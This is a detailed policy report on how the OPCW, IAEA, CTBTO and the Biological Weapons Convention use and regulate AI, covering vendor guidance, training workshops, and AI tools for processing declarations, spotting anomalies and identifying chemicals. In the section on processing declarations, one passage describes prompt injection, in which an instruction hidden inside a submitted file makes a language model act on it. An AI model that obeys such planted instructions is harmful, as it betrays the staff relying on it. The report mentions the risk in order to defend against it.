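The evidence is thin, and some of it is discouraging. Experts at an OPCW workshop (2017) compared voluntary and compulsory tools for chemical security, including their effect on how well sites protect dangerous chemicals. They found a very wide range of tools, from treaties and laws to industry codes and customer checks, but that range does not show whether any of them works.

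One of the voluntary schemes they considered was Responsible Care, which the chemical industry created in the 1980s to improve its safety and environmental record. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared American members with chemical companies outside the scheme and found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly. At the time, members faced no outside audit and no real penalty for doing nothing, so a company could benefit from the scheme's reputation without paying for improvements.

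In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical problems from software work. They told some of them to consider the code of the ACM, the main American computing society. The code had no observable effect on their decisions.

Neither study concerns weapons. The first measured pollution, and the second tested a single exposure to a code, so it cannot show what effect years of teaching and example might have. Both are still evidence against any plan that relies on publishing a code alone. Audits, customers who ask for proof and employers who act on breaches are more likely to change behaviour.

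### Does voluntary guidance bind only the willing?

OPCW guidance would have most effect on the vendors that need it least, because those that already check their users will welcome it and those that make money from anonymous customers can ignore it. Its defenders can reply that it need not persuade every vendor, because it supplies wording for people who have power over vendors. A legislature can copy it into a law, a university can put it into a software contract, and a company can adopt it as internal policy.

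The IAEA's recommendations on protecting nuclear material are a good test, because their path into law is easy to follow:

1. Experts wrote the first version in 1972, and the agency reissued it in revised form in 1975. It was advice, and no state had to follow it.
2. The United States later wrote it into its rules on nuclear exports. Under the regulations of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the receiving country must protect the material at least as well as the IAEA recommends.
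3. A foreign government that wants American nuclear material gives a written assurance that it will do so.
4. That government then has to make its own plant operators comply.

The United States controlled nuclear fuel that other countries needed, so even operators with no interest in the IAEA's advice had to follow it or go without the fuel. The IAEA's wording still mattered, because American officials did not have to invent a standard and foreign governments could accept one they had helped to revise. The Tianjin guidelines have had no sponsor with similar leverage, and diplomats still disagree over which verb to use.

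The case also shows a drawback of borrowing international recommendations. The American rules name a particular edition, so regulators have to amend the rules when the IAEA publishes a new one. A delay of a few years is tolerable for rules on guarding nuclear material, but AI guidance would be out of date by then. A law on AI vendors would work better if it set the duty, such as verifying users before giving them access to advanced functions, and left the technical details to a document that experts can revise.

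For AI chemistry tools, the nearest equivalents of the fuel supplier are large customers and funders. Drug companies and universities could refuse to buy from vendors that don't check their customers, and public research agencies could require developers they fund to test models before release. Company policy is a weaker safeguard because a company can change it alone. Sofi notes that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped from its safety policy a commitment to pause development if it could not show adequate safeguards, on the ground that competitors had made no equivalent promise. A contract or funding condition at least gives a second party the right to object. Neither applies to a programmer who writes software without a grant and puts it online for anyone to copy for free.

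## Training officials, inspectors and national authorities

Treaty organisations also run courses, because guidance is of little use to officials who do not understand the tools it covers. Training meets less resistance than any other AI work open to these organisations, because their treaties already promise assistance, a course puts no state under suspicion, and a government that wants one can pay for it without waiting for the others. But states that agree on training in general must still decide what to teach. At the Executive Council in March 2026, India (2026) stressed international cooperation in peaceful science but only took note of the OPCW working group's recommendations and asked for consultations on how they would work in practice.

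### Meetings held since 2024

The Rabat conference of October 2024 was more a forum for debate than a course. Its panels covered AI in chemical research, industry and counterterrorism, including the cybersecurity of chemical plants. The invitation to member states, *Global Conference* (OPCW, 2024), allowed each state to send two delegates at its own expense. In a joint press release with Morocco at the end of the conference, the OPCW (2024) promised to share with all members any AI technology it develops within its mandate.

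The OPCW held its first training event devoted to AI in Shanghai in June 2025, with China as co-organiser. The OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) describes four days of presentations, a group discussion and visits to a university and a chemical industry park. One expert showed robots that patrol plants around the clock, and participants watched a demonstration of an online tool that plans syntheses. Showing people how to use software that the OPCW's advisers worry about carries some risk, but the audience was small and every applicant needed endorsement from a national authority or diplomatic mission.

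A workshop in Seoul in April 2026 covered AI in the chemical industry. The OPCW's *Invitation to Apply for the Seoul Workshop* (2026) asked for at least five years' relevant experience and required participants to present cases from their own work. China hosted a second workshop, on trustworthy AI, in Hangzhou in September. According to Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026), the Hangzhou workshop included tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented emergency.

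| Event | Dates | Attendance | Delegates' costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabat | 22–24 October 2024 | 190 people, 46 states parties | Paid by their own side |
| Shanghai | 17–20 June 2025 | 39 people, 28 states parties | OPCW sponsorship for a limited number |
| Seoul | 14–16 April 2026 | 21 people, 18 countries | OPCW sponsorship for a limited number |
| Hangzhou | 1–4 September 2026 | Nearly 50 people, 31 countries | OPCW sponsorship for a limited number |

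The Hangzhou figures come from Chinese state media and may be a little high. *China's role in chemical safety hailed* (Wang, 2025) reported nearly 50 participants from 29 countries at the Shanghai workshop, while the OPCW reported 39 from 28. The three workshops reached at most 77 of the OPCW's 193 members, and fewer if any country attended more than once. Most countries sent only one or two people.

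Delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention have had shorter and cheaper training. UNIDIR and the convention's Implementation Support Unit run a series of online technical briefs for them. UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a 90-minute session on 5 February 2026, chaired by an official from the Unit, with speakers from the European Union's AI Office, the Future of Life Institute, the Beijing-based Concordia AI and the University of Cambridge. The Unit can keep up this kind of work with four staff, and delegates who missed the session can watch the recording, but a webinar doesn't give them practice in handling a case.

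### A programme for national authorities

In Recommendation 15, the OPCW working group called for a training programme for member states with six parts:

- the latest AI capabilities;
- recognising misuse, whether malicious or accidental;
- data governance, meaning the rules on who owns data and who may see it;
- data management, the daily work of keeping data reliable and protected;
- simulation and communication tools, especially for emergencies;
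- good practice for using AI in chemical production and research.

Two of the six parts concern data because national authorities hold declarations full of commercial secrets. An official who pastes a declaration into a public chatbot to translate it may breach confidentiality without meaning any harm. The group found that data protection varies widely between countries and that some lack adequate rules for sensitive information. It therefore proposed guidance in stages for states with few resources, starting with basic data governance and how to recognise misuse.

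The published topics for the Shanghai and Hangzhou workshops were mainly AI governance, industrial uses and the risks of misuse, and did not include the handling of declarations. Industrial uses attract participants, and chemical companies can demonstrate them on a site visit. Training in data protection is duller, but a national authority needs it before it starts using AI.

The group also proposed a central store of anonymised data that all members could use to develop and test AI tools. Removing names may not protect a company, because if a country has only one plant making a certain chemical, anyone who knows the industry can identify the plant from the country and the product. Invented data would be safer for training and would work just as well for most exercises.

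### Twinning

Under Recommendation 16, the secretariat would pair states that are advanced in AI with states that are starting out. The more advanced state would provide training, technical help and perhaps software or computing power. Its partner would contribute real problems from its own work, so that the help fits local conditions.

The model is a scheme for chemical laboratories that began in December 2002. Experienced laboratories mentor less experienced ones, evaluate them on site and help with infrastructure. The working group considers the scheme a proven success. The lessons it drew include the need for multi-year funding and clear criteria for choosing partners.

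The OPCW tests laboratories by sending them samples without telling them what is inside. A laboratory must do well in these proficiency tests to be designated to analyse samples from inspections, so its training can aim at a result that outsiders check. The OPCW's *Call for Applications for an Online Proficiency Testing Course* (2026) offered chemists two weeks of instruction for this purpose. No comparable test exists for a national authority's use of AI, so the OPCW would have to write one, or the partners in an AI training scheme would end up judging their own success.

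AI partnerships are also more politically sensitive than laboratory partnerships. A laboratory can learn a method from another country and then use it independently, but a national authority that learns to process declarations on its partner's software may continue to depend on that software, and possibly on servers abroad. Participants should practise on invented data, and any tool they take home should run on their own computers.

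### Simulated sites for inspectors

Recommendations 11 and 12 concern the OPCW's own staff. The group wants the secretariat to train inspectors and other field staff with extended reality, which includes headsets that show an artificial scene and glasses that add images to the real one. AI would make the scene respond to the trainee. In one example the group describes, the University of Vienna and the non-profit Fondazione SAFE created characters who react to tone and wording, and may give wrong answers if a trainee questions them aggressively. Inspectors could use such characters to practise interviewing frightened witnesses many times before they do it in the field.

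Recommendation 12 extends this to simulated chemical plants, production equipment and accidents. The same simulations could help prepare robots and drones for dangerous sites.

The group attached detailed conditions to the headset training:

- The secretariat should first work out which situations its staff need to practise.
- Trainees should use real detectors and protective equipment during the simulation.
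- Users should be able to write their own scenarios.
- An instructor must be able to watch, change or stop an exercise.
- The system must work offline, because it may record sensitive details of operations as well as trainees' heart rates and eye movements.

Headsets can make people sick, and realistic scenes may distress them. The group asked for support in such cases and for career protection for staff who cannot use the equipment.

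Virtual training avoids the danger of exercises with toxic chemicals, but it leaves out the heat, the smells, the weight of the equipment and much of the stress. Trainees who can restart a failed scenario may also treat it as a game or become overconfident. The group would therefore keep hands-on practice in sampling and decontamination, as well as exercises with real chemical warfare agents.

It also suggested that headset training can be far more effective than traditional methods, largely because instructors get so much data on each trainee. More data does not guarantee better work on a real site. The OPCW could test this fairly cheaply by giving half of a new group of inspectors the virtual training and the other half the same number of hours of ordinary instruction. Both halves would then take the same physical exercise, marked by examiners who do not know which training each inspector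 received.

### A possible course

A course for national authorities could take most of its structure from existing OPCW training and its subjects from Recommendation 15. The OPCW's *Call for Nominations for an International Integrated Advanced Course and Exercise* (2026) describes a course in Spiez, Switzerland, that starts with online lessons on chemical emergencies, followed by an on-site exercise. The class sizes, tests and pass marks below are illustrations, not OPCW plans.

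Eight countries would each send a team of three: an official who processes declarations, a government chemist, and a police or customs officer. These people would have to work together on a real case, but in some countries they may never have met. They would study online part-time for two weeks and then spend four days together. Each team would have to pass four tests.

| What the team must be able to do | Test | Pass mark |
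|---|---|---|
| Question an AI tool's synthesis plan | Find three errors planted in a plan for a harmless dye | Two errors found |
| Sort suspicious cases from innocent ones | Review 20 invented files, four of which show probable misuse | At least three of the four flagged, and no more than three of the 16 innocent files |
| Protect confidential data | Decide which of ten documents may go into a public chatbot | No confidential document released |
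| Check AI output | Compare 30 entries extracted by software with the original declarations, five of them wrong | Four errors found |

The second test penalises teams that flag everything, because most real alerts will be false. Teams should take a different version of all four tests before the course begins, so that the organisers can distinguish what participants learned on the course from what they already knew.

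Six months after the training, the OPCW would send each national authority a mock warning about AI misuse. The authorities would have agreed to the exercise but would not know the date. To respond well, an authority would have to reach the right chemist and police contact within three working days and keep confidential details out of unprotected email. This would test the office as well as the people who attended the training, some of whom may have changed jobs by then.

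If more countries applied than the course could take, the OPCW could choose participants by lot, then send the same mock warning to the trained authorities and those still waiting for a place. Suppose six of the eight trained authorities responded well, against three of eight on the waiting list. Even if the course had no effect, a gap at least that large in favour of training would occur by chance about one time in six, so the OPCW would need to combine results from several years before drawing a firm conclusion.

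### Does the training work?

Evaluators of training usually ask whether participants liked it, learned from it and later worked differently, and whether outcomes improved. Published accounts of the AI workshops mostly cover attendance and satisfaction. The OPCW concluded that the Shanghai workshop had increased participants' knowledge and helped them take part in policy discussions, but its account includes no test scores or later follow-up to support this.

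After the Seoul gathering, Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026) quoted a safety officer from a university in Manila, who called the AI applications he had learned about crucial to the university's planned digital inventory of chemicals. This is more informative than general praise because someone could check a year later whether the university had built the inventory and whether it used AI. But it is still only a statement of intent from one satisfied participant.

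In its circular *Invitation to apply for a Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety* (2026), India's national authority, the NACWC, required the people it sent to the OPCW's workshop in Hangzhou to write a report and give a short presentation when they returned. This spreads what they learned to colleagues at almost no cost. The OPCW could ask every sponsored participant to do the same, and to report again after six months on what their office had changed.

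Laboratory work is a better measure of results. UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, records that laboratories in Algeria, Japan, Poland and Türkiye joined the OPCW's designated network in 2024, giving every region at least one. Designation shows that a laboratory can do the work, but not how much OPCW training contributed, since these laboratories also had their own staff, budgets and experience. The IAEA's on-site reviews of nuclear security come closer to measuring conduct, but they assess a country's whole system rather than the effect of a particular course.

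### Who pays, who hosts and what they teach

The European Union and the United States paid for the working group that recommended more training, while Morocco, China and South Korea have hosted the main events. South Korea has supported the Seoul programme with voluntary contributions every year since 2011. Qatar agreed to fund a symposium for Asian states in Doha in November 2026, with AI among its themes. China was also involved in OPCW training before the training covered AI, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists eight joint courses on protection against chemical weapons and two for inspectors.

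Host countries influence what the workshops cover. The OPCW's *Invitation to Apply for a Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety* (2025) announced that the Shanghai event would highlight best practices in China, and it listed Chinese AI governance on the programme. China's regulatory system then served as the case study. The Hangzhou invitation also promised best practices from the host country, and the Seoul workshop presented South Korea's experience. Hosts naturally show what they know and are proud of, but participants who see only one country's rules may mistake them for the international norm.

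Hosts may also read political meaning into attendance. China's ambassador to the OPCW, Tan Jian, told China Daily that some African delegates had travelled more than 40 hours to Shanghai at their own expense, which he took as a sign of support for China's position on AI. But officials may instead travel that far because there is no comparable course closer to home.

That is also the best argument for accepting these offers. Both Chinese workshops were for countries with developing or transition economies, and the ambassador said that the Global South accounted for 80% of the participants in Shanghai. The OPCW covers travel, accommodation, meals and medical insurance for the participants it sponsors. A course that includes some national promotion is more useful to a small national authority than a balanced course that nobody funds. A Chinese venue doesn't exclude other views either, since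 the working group heard from both a Chinese research institute and Google DeepMind when it met in Shanghai.

Access is still narrower than the invitations suggest. Some delegates were not sponsored and paid their own way, and the workshops in Shanghai, Seoul and Hangzhou were in English only. The event in Rabat had interpretation in Arabic, French and Spanish, which helps officials in much of Africa and Latin America considerably.

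The OPCW plans to hold an AI workshop every year and has asked member states for contributions, so it will continue to need hosts. To limit a host's influence over the content, the OPCW could write a common core, with the same exercises and tests at every workshop, and leave the host one day for its own examples. Governments that dislike what another host teaches can offer to hold the next workshop.

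## Using AI in the organisations' own verification work

Five of the working group's 16 recommendations concern AI tools that the OPCW's secretariat could use itself. The tools would process declarations, find inconsistencies, identify chemicals, help staff with routine work and prepare the organisation for unfamiliar agents. The OPCW needs no authority over AI companies to use them, because it would be a customer.

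The OPCW's verification work would place heavy demands on an AI system. The organisation keeps confidential material on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks, so it cannot use a model that runs only on the developer's servers. Staff must be able to trace every figure to the page it came from. A mistake could lead the organisation to question an innocent government or miss a violation. Hackers are also a constant problem. Between October 2025 and March 2026 the secretariat blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and one advanced malware campaign, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The working group judged that any AI system handling this material would count as "high-risk" under frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act.

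By checking a model's output every day, OPCW staff would also learn what presentations cannot teach them, including which mistakes the model makes, how often it makes them, and how easily a tired reader accepts them. In March 2026 the Director-General described one AI-supported tool already in use, a platform that searches scientific publications, patents and news for equipment worth testing. The platform is not used to judge whether a state complies with the convention.

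### Processing declarations

Recommendation 7 concerns the declarations that about 90 states parties submit on their chemicals and facilities. The declarations arrive in six languages and range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of these states use non-standard formats, including handwriting, which OPCW staff must enter manually. This takes a lot of time, introduces transcription errors, and leaves the secretariat without the structured data it needs to follow trends or spot contradictions.

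The working group took its model from the IAEA, which already uses AI to help digitise states' reports. At the OPCW, the process would have five steps:

1. **Digitising.** Software turns each page into machine-readable text, and the secretariat keeps the original unaltered.
2. **Translating.** Software translates the text into English. A reviewer with a professional command of both languages checks the result, since one compound can have several names.
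3. **Extracting.** Software copies the relevant fields, such as the chemical and the quantity, into a structured record.
4. **Expert review.** A specialist compares the record with the original, edits it where necessary and approves it.
5. **Storage.** The approved record goes into a secure database that staff can search by meaning as well as by exact words. A log shows who digitised, checked, approved and later opened each declaration.

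The IAEA preserves states' reports "as declared", including typing errors and contradictions, and the group wants the OPCW to do the same. If software silently corrected a figure, the OPCW would no longer have the state's own statement, and the state could disown the record.

### One invented declaration

If a plant in a French-speaking country made 1.25 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical with a legitimate use in inks, the national authority might write "1,250 t", because French uses a comma as the decimal point. An English reader would take this to mean 1,250 tonnes. The convention requires states to declare plants that handle more than one tonne of this chemical a year, but routine inspections start only above ten tonnes, so the misreading would make the plant wrongly appear subject to them.

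| Step | What happens to the figure | Who could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Digitising | Software reads "1,250" correctly | There is no error yet |
| Translating | The same digits now stand in an English text | The bilingual reviewer, if the check covers numbers as well as words |
| Extracting | Software enters 1,250 tonnes | Anyone who compares it with last year's 1.1 tonnes |
| Expert review | The specialist opens the original and changes the entry to 1.25 tonnes | The specialist |
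| Storage | The log keeps both figures, the specialist's name and the time | A later auditor, if the specialist missed it |

The IAEA's system gives a confidence score to help staff find discrepancies, but a score might not help here, because the print is clear and the software read every character correctly. The thousandfold jump from the previous year is a much better warning. If everyone missed it, the OPCW might select the plant for inspection and learn of the misinterpreted comma only when the national authority protested on receiving the notice, which would be embarrassing.

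If the national authority itself had typed "12,50" by accident, the record would have to show 12.5 tonnes even if the specialist suspected a mistake, because reviewers may correct the software's errors but not the state's. The secretariat would then ask the state to clarify.

Even a low error rate produces many errors in a long declaration. Suppose a declaration contains 40,000 fields and the software gets 1% of them wrong (both figures are invented). A reviewer who catches nine in ten of those 400 errors will leave 40 in the approved record. To learn the true error rate, the OPCW would have to compare a random sample of fields with the originals. If a check of *n* random fields finds no errors, the error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. An error-free sample of 300 fields therefore shows only that the rate is below about 1%, and it takes 3,000 fields to show that it is below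 about 0.1%.

The group proposed starting with a small, closely supervised pilot. Staff would test the software on data with known answers and set an error rate that would trigger a wider review.

Declarations could also carry a prompt injection attack, in which someone hides an instruction in a document and a language model follows it as though a legitimate user had given it. An air gap helps prevent data leaks, but it does not stop an instruction that arrives inside a file. The group therefore asked for checks on incoming material and continuous monitoring.

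### Looking for anomalies

Once declarations are in a database, software can compare them. Under Recommendation 8, the secretariat would review its verification practices and identify where AI could help with such tasks. One example is examining transfer discrepancies, where one state's declared exports do not match its trading partner's declared imports. If one country reports exporting 40 tonnes of a chemical and the other reports importing 25, the cause may be a shipment that left in December and arrived in January. Software could check thousands of pairs of declarations for ordinary explanations like this and leave those it cannot explain to analysts.

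The group also suggested using satellite images to assess terrain and access before a mission, and searching public sources for relevant information. Germany supports a broad version of this. Korczynski told the Executive Council that AI could find patterns in the secretariat's data and in open sources that might otherwise be missed. India (2026) was more cautious, asking that any use of AI preserve human oversight and institutional accountability, keep data secure and remain consistent with existing verification benchmarks.

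India's caution is most justified for open sources, because a pattern in news stories and company websites may only show which countries publish more, whereas a mismatch between two declarations comes from governments' own reports.

### An assistant for staff

In Recommendation 13, the group proposed a secure chatbot for translating and summarising documents, drafting reports and answering technical questions. An inspector could ask it how a detector or a particular production process works. The IAEA's safeguards department already has such a chatbot, ChatSG, which runs on the agency's own computers without an internet connection.

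The OPCW might want an AI assistant to help its experts review documents from Syria. In January 2026 the Syrian authorities handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages, and in March OPCW experts were still analysing the scans. At two minutes a page, one person would need about 42 working weeks to read them once. An assistant could produce rough translations and summaries to help the experts decide what to read first. Each summary should link to the original page, because language models sometimes add false details, and a wrong place name could send a team to the wrong site.

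### Identifying chemicals

Laboratories identify chemicals largely from spectra, the patterns that instruments produce when they measure a substance. Software compares a spectrum with a library of known ones, which works well if the substance is in the library. AI can help by predicting the spectra of known structures to extend the library, or by proposing structures that would explain a measured spectrum. In Recommendation 9, the group asked the secretariat to evaluate such models and, where necessary, develop its own. A match with a predicted spectrum is weaker evidence than a match with a measured one, because the prediction may be wrong.

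The same recommendation covers combining data from several sensors. This works best when the sensors measure different properties, so that a substance that sets off a false alarm in one is unlikely to do so in another. Software can also adjust for the weather, for instance by giving a sensor less weight in conditions where it performs badly, such as dry air. The group cites a fire-detection system that combined gas readings with thermal images and classified every type of fire correctly in tests. Smoke is easy to produce for such tests, but realistic tests with chemical warfare agents are dangerous and expensive.

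Lack of data is an even greater problem when investigators want to know where a chemical came from. The OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), the report of a separate working group, explains that incidents are rare, reference collections are small and the information is too sensitive to share freely. Small samples also make it hard to establish how reliable a program is. If it correctly identified all of 20 independent test samples, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the same 95% confidence.

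The forensics group recommended exercises for the OPCW's designated laboratories, perhaps by adding samples to their regular proficiency tests. The OPCW had tried optional extra samples, but few laboratories took part. The group suggested giving the laboratories a realistic scenario, specific questions and more time.

### Preparing for unknown agents

Under Recommendation 14, the secretariat would explore whether AI could help it anticipate chemical threats that the convention's schedules do not cover. The aim is to estimate how such a chemical would behave, so that the OPCW can choose suitable detectors and protective clothing before anyone uses the chemical. Little information is publicly available even on the nerve agents whose addition to the schedules took effect in 2020.

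As evidence that such predictions can work, the AI group cites a 2018 study of 190,000 chemicals by Thomas Luechtefeld and colleagues. Their models achieved an average balanced accuracy of 87% across nine toxicity tests, compared with 81% when researchers repeated the animal tests. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of toxic chemicals correctly identified and the share of harmless ones correctly identified.) This is encouraging for chemicals in general, but the average could hide poor results for a small and unusual family such as nerve agents.

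This is the most sensitive of the proposed uses, because a good list of overlooked threats would also interest a weapon-maker. The recommendation does not specify controls. At a minimum, the work should stay inside the secure network, with access limited to a few named staff and every query logged. The OPCW could then share only the protective conclusions, such as the need for a different detector. The secretariat would also be wise to obtain the Executive Council's agreement first, so that no member state could later accuse it of designing weapons.

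### The AI Research Challenge

The OPCW has also paid outside researchers to look for useful applications. It launched its AI Research Challenge in July 2024 with money from the European Union and the United Kingdom. *Enhance OPCW's ability to detect and respond* (2025), a repost of the OPCW's announcement, names the four winning teams:

- The University of Alberta in Canada set out to predict new toxic compounds. According to *Developing AI-powered chemical language models to predict novel toxic compounds* (2025), the result would be a reference library for identifying known and unknown agents.
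- The United Kingdom's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory chose to look for distinctive chemical signatures in mass spectrometry data. *Using existing open-source data, developing AI tools* (2025) gives the purpose as comparing samples of chemical warfare agents.
- The Korea Military Academy planned a collection of data on the toxicity and vapour pressure of organophosphorus compounds, the family that includes most nerve agents. *Building a big data repository of organophosphorus compound toxicities and vapour pressures* (2025) lists better detection and mission planning among its uses.
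- The fourth team came from TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research.

The teams were due to submit their final reports by the end of 2025. In its March 2026 report, the AI working group was still looking forward to the results and gave no accuracy figures or error rates for any project. Although the challenge shows what the OPCW wants AI to do, it does not yet show whether AI can do it.

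If a team tests a model on randomly chosen compounds, the training data will probably still include close relatives of those compounds, and the model will look better than it is. A fairer test would withhold an entire chemical family from training.

Outsiders should also run the test, because Keunhong Jeong of the Korean team sits on the Scientific Advisory Board and, according to Hotchkiss and Mousannif, led one of the AI group's four subgroups. The group itself wanted designated laboratories to help validate any new models against reference standards.

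### Cameras and seismic stations

The IAEA is further ahead. Paul Schneeweiss of its safeguards department described the agency's tools to the AI working group in September 2025. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2025), IAEA staff already used AI every day to transcribe, translate and sort open-source information. Other tools were still prototypes, including one meant to find new buildings and other changes in satellite images and another meant to flag relevant events in surveillance recordings from nuclear facilities.

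Machine learning is well suited to reviewing surveillance images because most of them show nothing happening. A camera that takes a picture every five minutes produces about 105,000 a year. If software flagged 2% of them, an inspector would have to examine about 2,100 and could compare any movement of equipment with the operator's reports.

The software may miss evidence in the other 98% of images, which the inspector may never see. Suppose it misses a relevant image 10% of the time and a suspicious movement appears in three images. If the errors were independent, it would miss all three only once in a thousand cases, but poor lighting or a blocked view could spoil all three at once. Inspectors should therefore also check a random sample of the images that the software did not flag.

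The OPCW's summary of the talk gives no error rates for the IAEA's tools. Schneeweiss saw AI as a way to do easy tasks more efficiently and did not expect it to exceed human capabilities.

The CTBTO preparatory commission has a longer history with machine learning. Its data centre must work out which signals from stations around the world came from the same earthquake or explosion. *NET-VISA* (2013), by Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth, describes a program that does this by estimating where events are likely to occur, how their waves travel and how likely each station is to detect them. It then looks for the set of events that best explains the signals, taking into account stations that recorded nothing. The program missed about 60% fewer events than the automatic system then in use and found some that human analysts had overlooked.

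The CTBTO later adopted the program to suggest additional events to its analysts. The commission has a great advantage over the OPCW in testing such programs, because earthquakes supply new data every day. Nuclear explosions are much rarer, so a program that performs well on earthquakes may still miss a small or concealed nuclear test.

### The American proposal for biological weapons

The most ambitious proposal is for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty with the weakest institutions. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI verification system that "everyone can trust". SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* reports that American diplomats then used the Assembly's disarmament committee to invite other countries to join the initiative. In August 2026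 the convention still had no formal verification regime.

AI cannot make up for missing data. The IAEA and the OPCW can apply it to decades of declarations and inspection records, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has only voluntary reports from some of its members and no inspectors. Before AI could help verify that convention, governments would have to agree on what to collect, who may see it and who judges the result. Much the same questions divided them in earlier verification talks, which collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft protocol.

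A study by the London-based verification organisation VERTIC and King's College London gives a better idea of what to collect. The researchers borrowed a method from the IAEA, whose analysts map the routes by which a state could obtain material for a nuclear weapon. They mapped the steps from acquiring a biological agent to turning it into a weapon, and listed the signs each step might leave. UNIDIR reports that they compared these signs with the convention's yearly reports and found important gaps. Software that analysed only those reports would have the same gaps.

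The VERIBIO project at the University of Hamburg and the Technical University of Hamburg is developing a new source of data by using AI to monitor industrial fermentation without revealing a company's confidential methods. The model looks for changes in the "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain, which might mean someone has replaced it with one that produces a harmful agent. The work is at an early stage. A contaminated tank or a new supply of nutrients might also change the fingerprint, so the researchers will need to show how often the model raises false alarms. A comparison with normal production also would not reveal a harmful strain that the plant had used from the start.

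In recommendations published by UNIDIR, Cassidy Nelson proposes that countries start modestly, with a digital exercise in which AI searches trade data and open sources for simulated violations. This would be cheaper than a mock inspection and could measure the error rates needed for the American proposal. The organisers should include innocent but unusual cases and count false accusations as carefully as successful detections. They should also let several countries run the same test, since Russia or China would be unlikely to accept findings from a system that only the United States could examine.

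### Conditions for trust

States would have good reason to trust AI in verification if it were validated on the organisation's own data, humans made the decisions, accused states received explanations they could contest, and all states had equal access to the tools.

The CTBTO comes closest to meeting the condition on validation, because its analysts can check the software against new events every day. The OPCW working group concluded from the IAEA's experience that error checks should begin at the outset, but the published account of the IAEA's tools lacks the figures outsiders would need to judge them. The OPCW's declaration system was still only a recommendation in March 2026.

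The organisations most readily accept the condition that humans make the decisions. The IAEA leaves every decision important to verification to its experts, and Hotchkiss and Mousannif insist that human control must remain central at the OPCW. Whether this works in practice depends on how much time reviewers have. A reviewer who has to approve hundreds of records a day may sign them without really checking.

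The third condition is not yet met. The OPCW group wants states to know how the secretariat uses AI and what safeguards it applies, but an accused state also needs the reasons in its own case. It cannot rebut a confidence score of 92% without knowing what the score is based on. Full disclosure, however, could expose another country's confidential data or show violators how to avoid detection. The best solution is to treat an AI result only as a lead. Inspectors would then look for documents, samples or images that support the suspicion independently of the model, and the state could challenge that evidence in the usual way.

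Access to AI resources is unequal, although the CTBTO already gives all its signatories the sensor data they need to make their own assessments. India has promoted the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary framework for sharing AI resources that several states endorsed in February 2026. The OPCW cannot share its database as the CTBTO shares sensor data, because members' declarations contain secrets. But it could give every national authority the software that extracts data from declarations, so that each authority could check how the OPCW's system would read its figures before submitting them. For example, a French-speaking country that writes 1.25 tonnes of thiodiglycol as "1,25" could see whether the software misreads the comma.

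## Winning the approval, money and staff

To build software that reads declarations, the OPCW needs specialists, money to pay them and enough agreement among its members that nobody blocks the work. The working group could not provide any of these. Its 16 recommendations have no cost estimates, and other people have to turn them into posts, contracts and decisions.

### What each recommendation needs

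The table sorts the recommendations by the main thing each still requires. The sorting is a judgement based on their content, and some recommendations would fit more than one category.

| Recommendation | Main need | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring AI | Secretariat's own decision | Staff time |
| 3. Links with outside bodies | Secretariat's own decision | Choosing among many forums |
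| 4. Vendor list | Secretariat's own decision | Keeping it current |
| 5. Partnerships with developers and journals | Secretariat's own decision | Partners' willingness |
| 8. Review of verification practices | Secretariat's own decision | Members' doubts about open sources |
| 2. Monitoring automated laboratories | Money or posts | Exercises need specialists |
| 7. Declarations system | Money or posts | Maintenance over many years |
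| 9. Models for identifying chemicals | Money or posts | Scarce test data |
| 10. AI staff | Money or posts | The Conference authorises posts |
| 11. Extended-reality training | Money or posts | Equipment soon becomes outdated |
| 12. Simulated plants and incidents | Money or posts | Cost of realistic models |
| 13. Secure assistant | Money or posts | Offline computing power |
| 14. Unknown agents | Money or posts | Political sensitivity |
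| 15. Training programme for states | Money or posts | Dependence on host countries |
| 6. Indicators of misuse | Action by states | States must send experts and share cases |
| 16. Twinning | Action by states | Finding willing pairs |

The five recommendations that the OPCW secretariat could start on its own would mostly produce lists, contacts and reviews. The nine that need money or posts include almost everything that would change the daily work of inspectors and declaration officers. The OPCW could therefore truthfully report progress on nearly a third of the recommendations within a year without any change to its verification work.

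Two of the expensive recommendations, those for the declarations system and the assistant, include a cheap first step. The OPCW working group asked the secretariat to consider compatibility with AI whenever it buys software or modernises its computers. This could spare the OPCW from replacing a new records system a few years later.

### How states responded in March 2026

States had little time to read the 120-page report before they discussed it. CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents* dates it to 3 March 2026, and the Executive Council's session opened on 10 March. According to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026), staff briefed the Council on the group's work and 18 delegations spoke. The Council took no decision, so it neither instructed the Director-General to act nor prohibited him from acting. At the same session it formally noted his paper on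 terrorism, which is a mild form of recognition, but it did not note the AI report.

The Cypriot ambassador, Spyros Attas, spoke for the European Union's 27 members, and 13 other countries aligned themselves with his statement. Attas (2026), in *Statement of the European Union*, welcomed the findings and recommendations and wanted experts to assess AI continuously. He asked for a process open to all states parties, with contributions from outside experts and civil society. He also offered further voluntary funding for work that would inform later policy discussions and decisions, wording that fits studies and workshops better than permanent posts.

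India was more reserved. Besides the consultations and human oversight already mentioned, it wanted members to examine what the recommendations would cost and how they might affect the secretariat's structure and priorities. It also wanted wider discussion of whether to include AI ethics in the OPCW's education and outreach. The questions about cost are fair, since the working group had not answered them. But consultations among 193 states can postpone a decision indefinitely, and India did not propose a deadline.

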